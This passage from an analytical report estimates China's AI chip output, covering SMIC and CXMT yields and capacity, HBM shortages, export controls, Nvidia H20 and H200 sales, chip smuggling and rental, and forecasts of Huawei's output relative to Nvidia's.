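Engineers call one round of this technique "double patterning" and two rounds "quadruple patterning". N+3 uses quadruple patterning for the fins and the lowest layer of wiring, and double patterning for the next two layers of wiring. TSMC's N6 process, which has similar density, needs only double patterning for its wiring.

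Every round takes time and adds chances for error, and the later exposures must line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. If 30 extra steps each ruined 1% of the dies, the fab would lose 26% of them. But this method also shifts work from lithography, where China depends on ASML, to coating and etching, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest.

SMIC's N+3 process fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* calls this an indisputable achievement, because TSMC uses EUV lithography for some of N6's layers and SMIC uses none. But N6 is several generations old, and TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, reaches about 224 million. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found that N+3 falls well short of even the 5 nm processes of TSMC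 and Samsung.

Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre on its next process, N+4, and 164 million on N+5. These figures reflect what is physically plausible, not SMIC's specifications. N+4 would probably need quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer, and N+5 would move the power wiring to the back of the wafer. Each step would cost more than the last and leave less room for error.

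### How many good dies come off a wafer?

SMIC's yields are uncertain, so the table below shows what different reports imply for the 910C's logic dies, which are about 665 square millimetres, and the 950's, which are about 400. It uses the yield formula from the first section, Y = e^(−D × A). The first defect rate is implied by Epoch AI's phone-chip example, and the second is the rate at which 40% of the larger dies would work.

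| | 665 mm² die | 400 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dies on a 300 mm wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield at 0.26 defects per cm² | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 51 |
| Yield at 0.138 defects per cm² | 40% | 58% |
| Working dies per wafer | 32 | 82 |

Fabs with higher defect rates gain more from small dies. Shrinking the die gives Huawei 3.6 times as many working dies per wafer at the higher defect rate and 2.6 times as many at the lower one. The 3.6 figure is slightly above the 3.3 in the earlier section because large dies also waste more space at the wafer's round edge.

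The 40% yield figure comes from a Financial Times report of February 2025. Tsai and Li report in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* that this yield made the Ascend line profitable for the first time, and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. Cambricon's reported yield is much lower, with Tom's Hardware reporting that about four in five of its dies from SMIC miss their targets for defects, speed or voltage. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, the formula predicts a 20% yield for a die of about 620 square millimetres.

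The two reports may measure different things. The 910C figure could refer to finished chips or single dies, and it could include dies that Huawei sells with faulty sections switched off, as the company may do in the Atlas 350 card. No comparable public figure exists for the 950's dies on N+3, which matter most in 2026.

AI chips also compete with phone processors for wafers. A wafer yields enough good dies for 25 Ascend 950s, or about 320 phone processors if 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. One Ascend therefore uses as much of a wafer as about 13 phone processors. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) say in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC gave AI dies a fairly small share of its capacity in 2025 because phone chips made better business sense.

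### Does SMIC have enough capacity?

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, each with two logic dies. If a wafer yields 51 working dies and a fifth of the finished packages fail, each wafer provides about 20 working chips. Huawei would then need around 53,000 wafers for the year, or 4,400 a month.

Estimates of how much SMIC can make differ widely. Patel and colleagues put its capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), which relies on a Nikkei report, puts China's output of such chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers in February 2026, presumably per month. Some of the difference may be because Patel and colleagues estimate capacity, while TrendForce reports output.

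If SMIC's advanced capacity is 45,000 wafers a month, the Ascend 950 would need only a tenth of it. If capacity is 20,000 and Huawei also needs 40 million phone processors a year, the phone chips would take another 10,000 wafers a month, leaving about 5,000 for every other customer. If N+3 also had twice the assumed defect rate, the Ascend 950 alone would need about 12,500 wafers a month, more than the 10,000 left after the phone chips.

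*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes manufacturing capacity as a more immediate constraint than design skill. This is plausible for the smaller designers, which must compete with Huawei for wafers. The claim doesn't show whether logic or memory is scarcer, since a company can be short of both.

McGuire suggests that TSMC made most or all of Huawei's earlier AI dies. If so, a rapid increase at SMIC in 2026 would be hard to believe, which is a stronger reason to suspect that logic-die production is the limit. However, the 950PR has been in mass production since early 2026, so SMIC seems able to make the smaller dies in quantity. Huawei's figure of 750,000 for the year is a shipping plan, which is weaker evidence than deliveries.

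### New fabs and the fivefold target

China wants to raise its 7 nm and 5 nm output to 100,000 wafers within one to two years, according to Nikkei's sources, some of whom say it wants another 500,000 by 2030. The second target looks extremely ambitious, given that TSMC makes about 1.3 million wafers a month across all its processes, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

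SMIC's spending doesn't suggest a fivefold expansion by the company alone. It invested $8.1 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about the same in 2026, according to TrendForce. Much of this money goes into older processes. TrendForce also reports longer waits for equipment.

Other companies are beginning to add capacity. Heise online, citing Reuters, reports that China's second-largest foundry, Hua Hong, has started 7 nm production and expects to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Ahmad and Wagner say SMIC is licensing its two latest processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to. By the calculation above, 4,400 wafers a month, though far below TSMC's output, would be enough for all the Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

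Huawei is also building its own network of fabs. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cite reports that these fabs could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. That does not seem to have happened yet, since in September 2026 Epoch AI still expected SMIC to make most of Huawei's new AI dies.

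SMIC's recent results show strong demand but provide little information about AI processors. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC was raising wafer prices by August. In the third quarter, its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes SMIC's co-chief executive crediting "AI-related chips". The examples are power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which go into AI servers and other equipment but don't run AI models.

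### Why HBM is harder to make than ordinary memory

HBM begins as ordinary DRAM wafers. The manufacturer etches tiny holes through each die and fills them with copper, so that signals and power can pass between layers. It then grinds the wafers down to about 50 micrometres, cuts them into dies, and bonds them in stacks of eight or more.

One bad layer can ruin a whole HBM stack. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that CXMT's yield on HBM3E, its most advanced version, is only 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. If all the losses came from adding layers to an eight-layer stack, SK Hynix would succeed with about 96% of layers and CXMT, at a yield of 25%, with about 84%. That moderate difference per layer would be enough to make SK Hynix's yield of finished stacks almost three times CXMT's.

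CXMT had planned to mass-produce the older HBM3 in 2026 and had already sent samples to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later reported that production had slipped to the second half of the year. In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company was making small quantities of HBM3E. By late October, CXMT was planning limited production within two months, according to Reuters.

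One of Reuters' sources said the new memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E in tests. It is also likely to cost more than foreign equivalents. Samsung was selling the next generation, HBM4, by July.

CXMT is going ahead with production at lower yields than a manufacturer would normally accept, because Chinese designers can't get enough advanced memory elsewhere. Reuters reported in September that Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers had raised AI chip prices by 20–50%, as memory costs made it harder to increase production.

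### The evidence that memory is the tightest limit

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million of Huawei's 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. They expected Huawei to finish only 805,000 chips from all its dies, including those from TSMC, because it was short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They noted that Beijing had asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but had not asked for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. That request is consistent with a memory shortage, though it could have had other motives.

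Patel and colleagues also forecast that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. They calculated that Huawei could make more than five million if HBM were unlimited and SMIC used all its advanced capacity for Ascends. The five million figure is best read as a ceiling, because it is based on the higher estimate of SMIC's capacity and leaves none of it for phone chips.

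A year later, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026. The two estimates also imply similar amounts of memory. The 950DTs would contain about 23 million GB, compared with 32–38 million GB for the 910Cs in the earlier estimate, but the 950DT figure covers only Huawei, which Epoch AI assumes gets about three-quarters of CXMT's HBM. Both estimates draw on SemiAnalysis's work, so they are not fully independent.

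In their 2025 forecast, Patel and colleagues did not account for Huawei's ability to ship chips without HBM. They thought Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 unless it obtained more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips includes 750,000 950PRs, which use slower memory, and about 510,000 chips with stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

### CXMT's plans for HBM

CXMT has plenty of DRAM capacity but uses little of it for HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate how both will grow:

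| End of year | All DRAM (wafers a month) | HBM (wafers a month) | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

The sixfold increase during 2026 will have much less effect on that year's chip output. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to get from starting a wafer to finishing the AI chip, so chips finished in 2026 depend on wafers that CXMT starts between August 2025 and July 2026. If HBM capacity rises steadily through 2026, it averages only about 9,000 wafers a month over those 12 months.

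Yield matters as much as capacity. If CXMT raised its yield from 25% to SK Hynix's 70%, the same wafers would produce 2.8 times as many working stacks. At 30,000 wafers a month, that would be like adding 54,000 wafers a month at the old yield. CXMT has already sent customers a second version of its HBM3E with changes meant to improve yield, according to Reuters.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to limit its HBM output, because ordinary DRAM currently earns higher margins. CXMT's operating margin was about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. A wafer used for HBM at a 25% yield probably earns much less than one used for phone or server memory. Wang and colleagues therefore assume in their forecast that the government will push CXMT to make more HBM than it otherwise would.

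Such pressure can't produce HBM immediately. In 2025, Patel and colleagues found that CXMT had not yet installed the equipment to convert its ordinary DRAM lines. They argued that once it had, China could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers. The shortage is therefore mainly a problem of stacking equipment, yield and priorities, not a lack of DRAM factories.

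Other Chinese companies could add to the supply. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* reports that the government is pressing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with three smaller companies, JHICC, Swaysure and XMC. Their contribution is small for now. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT.

### Saving HBM with slower or smaller memory

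Huawei works around the shortage mainly by giving the 950PR slower memory, probably close to the LPDDR that CXMT already makes in large volumes. In September 2026, CXMT announced mass production of a new DRAM generation that includes higher-capacity LPDDR dies, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026).

750,000 950PRs can read prompts nearly as fast as 750,000 950DTs, but they write answers only about as fast as 300,000 950DTs, because each has 40% of the 950DT's memory bandwidth. Patel and colleagues consider such memory unsuitable for large-scale inference or for training leading models with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and learns from their scores. That judgement is probably too harsh for a chip used only to read prompts, but a data centre would then need other chips to write the answers.

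Chipmakers can also save HBM by putting less in each chip. Huawei lists a 96 GB version of the 950DT with the same 4 TB/s of bandwidth as the 144 GB version, and Epoch AI assumes that the 2026 chips are the smaller version. The HBM in 240,000 of the smaller chips would be enough for only 160,000 of the larger ones. However, customers must spread a big model over more chips when each has less memory.

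Huawei seems likely to keep using slower memory, since it plans to give the 960PR only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth. But pairing more computing power with scarce memory takes more logic silicon, so the supply of SMIC's wafers could become the bottleneck instead of memory.

### Packaging

Packaging is a smaller obstacle in 2026 because China has large, experienced packaging companies, including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. Wccftech reports that JCET showed a package for HBM3E at a Chinese trade fair in 2026.

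Epoch AI assumes that 20% of Huawei's AI chips fail in packaging. If Huawei's suppliers cut that rate to 10%, they would still get 12.5% more chips from the same dies and memory.

Each new Ascend chip will be harder to make than the last. The N+4 process should increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the speed that Huawei plans to add by 2028 has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Each failed package will then waste more silicon and memory.

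### Which machines China still imports

Foreign suppliers still receive about two-thirds of China's spending on chipmaking equipment, but China's dependence on them varies by manufacturing step. Chinese toolmakers are strongest in etching and thin-film deposition and remain weak in high-end measuring equipment. SMIC's advanced processes rely on ASML's lithography machines.

Some of the foreign machines are not strictly controlled. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that ASML could still sell its NXT:1980, a DUV machine capable of 7 nm production, to China, including some SMIC sites. The rules depend partly on what a fab makes, so a machine bought for older chips may be technically able to make advanced ones.

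The equipment for stacking memory is a similar mixture. The table combines Epoch AI's survey of stacking tools with Patel and colleagues' account of bonding machines:

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes through the die | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Lam only |
| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials and Lam (US), Tokyo Electron | Yes |
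| Thinning the wafer | Disco and Accretech (Japan) | Limited |
| Cutting out the dies | Disco, Panasonic (Japan) | No |
| Bonding the layers with heat and pressure | Hanmi (South Korea) | Yes, for advanced models |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA and Onto (US), Camtek (Israel) | No |

Patel and colleagues play down the bonding controls because CXMT can run older machines more slowly without adding much to its costs. They also say Japanese suppliers can still provide leading equipment for making the holes.

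Chinese substitutes for foreign chipmaking machines are appearing. In March 2026, Naura introduced a machine for hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly without solder. Hwatsing makes machines that polish wafers, and Huawei's toolmaker, SiCarrier, has raised $2.8 billion. But Chinese machines often need foreign parts. Patel and colleagues cite VAT, a Swiss supplier of vacuum components that doesn't face the same controls as American firms. The domestic share of equipment sales therefore overstates how well Chinese factories could manage without imports.

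### What tighter controls would do

The United States has often announced new export controls on chipmaking equipment before its allies were ready to match them. According to Patel and colleagues, Japan and the Netherlands have sometimes followed six months later and sometimes not at all. Chinese companies use the delay to stockpile equipment, which can also reach them through third countries. CXMT bought several years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected to be put on the US Entity List.

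If all the main supplier countries adopted matching rules, these gaps would close, but mostly for future factories. Machines already in China would keep running, and stockpiled ones would still allow some expansion. The effect on AI chip output might therefore take years to appear.

A ban on maintenance and spare parts would work sooner, because it would affect machines already in use. Suppose SMIC's lithography machines ran 75% of the time instead of 90%. If lithography were the slowest step, the fab would process a sixth fewer wafers. If poorer alignment also raised defects from 0.26 to 0.35 per square centimetre, the yield of a 400-square-millimetre die would fall from 35% to 25%. Together, the two changes would cut output of working dies by about 42%. These numbers are illustrative, and Chinese engineers might keep the machines in better condition. Processes that use quadruple patterning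 would probably suffer most, because they leave little room for misalignment.

Such a ban would reduce SMIC's output of logic dies, but it might not reduce the number of finished AI chips as long as HBM is scarcer than logic dies. Controls on the tools for making and stacking HBM would affect the current bottleneck more directly. Patel and colleagues, who favour tighter controls, argue that the tool controls should cover all of China, because JCET and Tongfu are developing the same stacking processes and could take over the stacking if the rules applied only to CXMT.

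## How much foreign computing power still reaches China?

Foreign technology has supplied a large part of China's AI computing power, but most of these sources were shrinking by the end of 2026. Huawei had nearly used up the foreign dies and memory it acquired before the rules tightened. Nvidia sold Chinese companies roughly 100,000 H200 chips during the year and then stopped shipping. Smuggled and rented chips probably matter more than those sales, but they are much harder to count.

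| Channel | Size | H100-equivalents (H100e) | Situation at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies for Huawei | Nearly 3 million dies | About 900,000 | Nearly used up |
| HBM bought in 2024 | 13 million stacks | About 1 million | Nearly used up |
| Nvidia's sales in 2025 | Up to 2.2 million chips | About 330,000 if all were H20s | Over |
| H200 sales in 2026 | 100,000–130,000 chips | 100,000–130,000 | Stopped |
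| H200s stored in Hong Kong | 600,000 chips | 600,000 | Waiting for Beijing's approval |
| Smuggled AI chips, through 2025 | Uncertain | 660,000 | Probably continuing |
| Smuggled HBM, 2025 and 2026 | Enough for 230,000 Ascends | About 155,000 | Probably continuing |
| Chips rented abroad | Unknown | Probably far below 3.6 million | Large users need a licence |

The first two rows overlap almost completely, because Huawei put most of the TSMC dies and the stockpiled memory into the same chips.

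### TSMC's dies and the memory stockpile

Huawei obtained its nearly three million TSMC dies in 2023 and 2024 through an intermediary, which Epoch AI names as the Chinese company Sophgo. Epoch AI estimates that the 2024 purchases came to about $500 million of 7 nm wafers. Each Ascend 910C contains two logic dies, so three million dies are enough for 1.5 million chips. If a fifth of the packages fail, 1.2 million chips remain, equivalent to about 900,000 H100s.

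Epoch AI's production estimates suggest when the dies will run out. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 of the single-die 910B and 610,000 of the two-die 910C. These chips used 1.9 million dies, including those lost in failed packages. The 430,000 910Cs expected in 2026 would need another 1.1 million, for a total of three million.

That match is partly luck. Huawei also used TSMC dies in chips it made before late 2024, which would have used up the stockpile sooner, but SMIC made some of the later dies, which would have made it last longer. The end of 2026 is still a reasonable estimate, and Epoch AI's own model also projects that the stockpile will run out that year.

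A new US rule makes a repeat harder. Law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that fabs must presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips that need a licence. Since November 19, 2026, fabs have had fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is based.

Chinese firms bought their 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last few months of 2024, before the new controls took effect. Allowing for packaging failures, the stacks are enough for about 1.3 million 910Cs, close to the number that the TSMC dies could supply.

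Most of Huawei's leftover memory stacks are HBM2E, an older generation, so the company can't simply use them in its newer chips. The 96 GB version of the Ascend 950DT needs four faster stacks of 24 GB each. The old stacks are therefore useful mainly for the 910C.

About 370,000 H100 equivalents of Huawei's 2026 output, or 42% of the total, use foreign memory that was stockpiled or smuggled. Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will have to replace most of that memory by using Chinese memory or smuggling more.

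### The H20 ban and its reversal

The H20, Nvidia's slowed-down chip for China, equals only 0.15 H100e in arithmetic. But it has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, which no Ascend chip matched until the 950DT in late 2026, so its H100e figure greatly understates how useful it is for generating answers.

In April 2025, the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, which halted sales. It reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from these sales. By then, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

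According to market data, Nvidia supplied 2.2 million chips to China in 2025. If all of them were H20s, they would equal about 330,000 H100e. The true figure may be much lower, since the US government and then the Chinese government held back sales that year.

### What happened to the H200

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes the rules that followed on January 15. Officials review each application individually, and the chips must first enter the United States for laboratory tests, which makes them subject to a 25% tariff. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires buyers to screen remote users, and applicants must list any who are in China or work for a Chinese-owned company.

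Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Financial Times report that Beijing told technology companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations. But US regulators wanted the same chips to stay in China. Buyers couldn't satisfy both governments, and shipments stalled at customs.

The sales then went as follows:

- **March 2026:** Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said the company had received US licences and was restarting H200 production.
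- **August:** ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal. The US limit was 100,000 per company. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* added that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.
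- **November 6:** About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).
- **November 17:** Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume.

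Kress gave no reason for the halt, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 family in the quarter to October 25, or 2.2% of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for that quarter.

At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 96,000 H200s. Sales in the previous quarter were less than 1% of $89 billion, or fewer than 36,000 chips at the same price. The total for the year is therefore about 100,000 to 130,000. Washington had approved ten buyers, so this total fits reports that several large internet companies received about 10,000 chips each.

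At the same price, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $15 billion, more than four times the most Nvidia could have earned from H200 sales to China. Either most of them didn't appear in Nvidia's reported sales to China, or the two sources overstated their number.

If the stock is real, Beijing could add 600,000 H100e to the mainland's computing power by approving the imports. That is between a third and a half of what Chinese designers will produce in 2026. But the chips lose some of their appeal as Huawei's improve. In September 2026, Huawei brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. On paper it matches the H200's arithmetic speed and has twice its memory bandwidth, but the first large systems using it are due only from the second quarter.

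### Testing the scenario of three million H200s

When Trump announced the policy, McGuire calculated the effect of Nvidia selling China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The first year's sales alone would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split those chips equally, each would get 750,000, enough to build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest operating in December 2025.

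Nvidia actually sold about 3–4% as many chips as in the scenario. ByteDance and Tencent were each known to have received about 10,000, one seventy-fifth of the 750,000 in the scenario. Even if Beijing released all the chips in Hong Kong, the total would be only about a quarter of three million.

McGuire presented the three million figure as an assumption, so the low sales don't refute the calculation, but they show that it was a poor guide to the policy's effect in 2026. Under the US limit, the ten approved companies together could have bought at most one million chips, and Beijing allowed far fewer.

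McGuire also considered China's earlier refusal to import the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", meant to win access to better chips. That now looks less likely, because Beijing withheld most approvals for months even after Washington offered a much better chip. China may have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but the simpler explanation is that it wanted to protect demand for Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

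### Smuggled AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, which is about a third of all the computing power in China at the time. This is a median estimate and is very uncertain.

An earlier estimate counts chips instead of computing power. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The two medians are compatible if smuggling grew in 2025 and shifted toward faster chips. For example, it takes only about 260,000 of Nvidia's B300s to provide 660,000 H100e.

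Researchers have to infer the total number of chips smuggled into China, using court records, press reports and chips that seem to be missing from other data. Court records cover only the cases that investigators found, and press reports may describe the same shipment twice. Chips that seem to be missing may be in a warehouse or an undisclosed data centre.

Known cases account for only a small part of Epoch AI's estimate. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced a case in which the defendants had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s. Earlier that year, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving $390 million of servers, whose final destination was unclear.

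At $30,000 each, 660,000 H100e would cost about $20 billion. The two cases together amount to less than 3% of that. Either investigators catch very little of the trade or the estimate is too high, and the cases alone don't show which.

### Smuggled memory

The evidence on smuggled HBM is even weaker. Two distributors of Samsung memory face allegations of supplying China, and both publish their monthly revenue. Epoch AI treats their revenue above normal levels as sales of smuggled HBM, converts it to memory at $15 per GB and assumes 80% goes to Huawei.

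This gives Huawei enough memory for 150,000 extra 910Cs and 80,000 950DTs, or about 155,000 H100 equivalents in total. The estimate implies about $450 million of smuggled memory in 2025 and $180 million in 2026.

Rising prices could produce the same pattern without any smuggling. DRAM prices more than quadrupled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so a distributor selling the same amount of memory to the same customers would have reported far higher revenue. Smuggled HBM may also cost more than $15 per GB, and at $30 the same revenue would represent half as much memory.

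### Renting chips in other countries

US rules long let Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips from cloud providers but required a licence to own them, even abroad. In May 2026, the US government confirmed that the licence requirement covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and has applied since November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

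It is hard to estimate how much foreign computing power Chinese companies rent, because statistics usually assign a chip to its owner or location, not its user. A rough ceiling is the computing power of all countries other than the United States and China, which was about 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, or about 18% of the world's AI computing power. Chinese customers can have used only part of that, since it also serves Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and other countries. They may also have rented some chips in the United States, which this ceiling excludes.

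Losing rented chips would hurt some Chinese developers badly. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to them. If Moonshot's pace depended only on computing power, this would imply that about half of its computing power is abroad. That inference is crude, but it suggests that at least one leading lab relies heavily on rented chips.

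### The rule of November 19, 2026

The United States now requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the rule as an extension of existing limits on ownership, since a company can train a powerful model on chips it does not own.

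"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), the measure used in the US export rules. About 760 H100s or 220 B300s reach that level, and that many B300s fill roughly three racks. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that work as a single system.

A total of 760 H100s is very little for training a large model. At 30% utilisation, they would need about 17 months to perform the roughly 10²⁵ operations that Meituan's LongCat 2.0 took. They would still be useful for running models or for smaller experiments, so the rule restricts training more than inference.

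Data centres that already supply more than this to Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials will decide on licences case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users.

The rule also targets smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

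How much computing power the rule removes will depend on how many licences the Bureau grants and how well data centres check who their customers are. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

As of December 3, Congress was considering stricter chip export controls in the annual defence bill, and lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

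### The argument over selling chips to China

Huang argues that selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology. Developers who use Nvidia's chips write software for CUDA, while those who can't get them help improve Huawei's alternative. In an interview quoted by Tom's Hardware, Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. AI models around the world might then run best on non-American hardware.

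McGuire answers that Huawei can't make enough chips to be a serious rival, so each H200 sold to China adds to the country's computing power instead of taking a sale from Huawei. Large imports would help Chinese labs catch up with American ones. They could also let Chinese cloud companies compete abroad, where McGuire found no large AI data centre owned and operated by a Chinese company.

McGuire has the stronger argument in the short term. Chinese chip designers were short of memory and raising their prices in 2026. When suppliers can already sell everything they make, imports mostly meet demand that would otherwise go unmet.

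Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period. Scarcity has brought Huawei customers and money, and the company expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Cheaper and more plentiful Nvidia chips would probably have reduced that revenue, leaving Huawei less to invest. DeepSeek has also begun adapting its models and software to Huawei's chips, as Huang feared.

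American sales probably could not have prevented this, though, because the United States can't make the Chinese government accept a lasting dependence on American chips. Guangdong and Beijing set targets for domestic AI chips in early 2024, a year before the H20 ban. In 2026, the central government held back H200s that Chinese companies wanted and Washington was willing to license.

Renting gives each side some of what it wants. Chinese developers who rent Nvidia chips keep using CUDA, and the United States can cut off their access later, which it can't do with a chip already in China. But while the access lasts, a lab can train on rented chips just as well as on chips it owns. The Bureau now has to weigh that risk against the value of keeping Chinese developers on American technology in each licence decision.

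## How is the gap projected to change by 2030?

The two most detailed forecasts both put Huawei far behind Nvidia for years. McGuire expected Huawei to make 1–2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027. Epoch AI expects about 1% in 2028 if Huawei can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei's output in 2030 reaches 12–18% of Nvidia's projected 2028 output. Forecasts that sound much better for China are mostly about Chinese companies' share of the Chinese market.

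### McGuire's forecast to 2027

In December 2025, McGuire made a median and a high set of assumptions about Huawei:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

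In the median case, the share falls from below 3% to 1% by 2027. It falls in both cases even though Huawei's chip count grows faster than Nvidia's, because Nvidia's average chip gets much faster and Huawei's doesn't.

The 2% figure can be checked by converting Nvidia's and Huawei's output to H100-equivalents (H100e). McGuire assumes that each new Nvidia chip makes up 20% of production in its first year and 80% in its second, so Nvidia's 2027 output would be 80% Rubins and 20% Rubin Ultras. If the Rubin Ultra is twice as fast as the Rubin, that output equals about 107 million H100e. Four million Ascend 950s equal about 2 million H100e. Even 80 million of them, a hundred times Huawei's 2025 output in the high case, would provide less than 40% of Nvidia's total.

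McGuire argues for keeping the export controls, and a low estimate for Huawei would support that argument. The high case largely addresses this possible bias. The assumptions about Nvidia are more doubtful. McGuire calls them relatively conservative, but the 107 million H100e assumed for 2027 is more than Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

Since then, Nvidia has also delayed Rubin Ultra to 2028, and Huawei has moved up the first version of the Ascend 960 from the last quarter of 2027 to the first. If Nvidia makes 50% more chips in 2027 than in 2026, all of them Rubins, and half of Huawei's chips are 960s, Nvidia would make about 78 million H100e. Huawei would make 1.5 million in the median case and 3 million in the high case, or 2–4% of Nvidia's output. In the high case, Huawei would roughly keep its 2026 share instead of losing half of it.

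### Epoch AI's forecast to 2028

McGuire assumes a number of chips. Epoch AI starts from the memory Huawei can get and works out how many chips it would fill. The gap in output is then the product of two ratios:

gap = (Nvidia's usable HBM ÷ Huawei's usable HBM) × (Nvidia's computing power per GB ÷ Huawei's computing power per GB).

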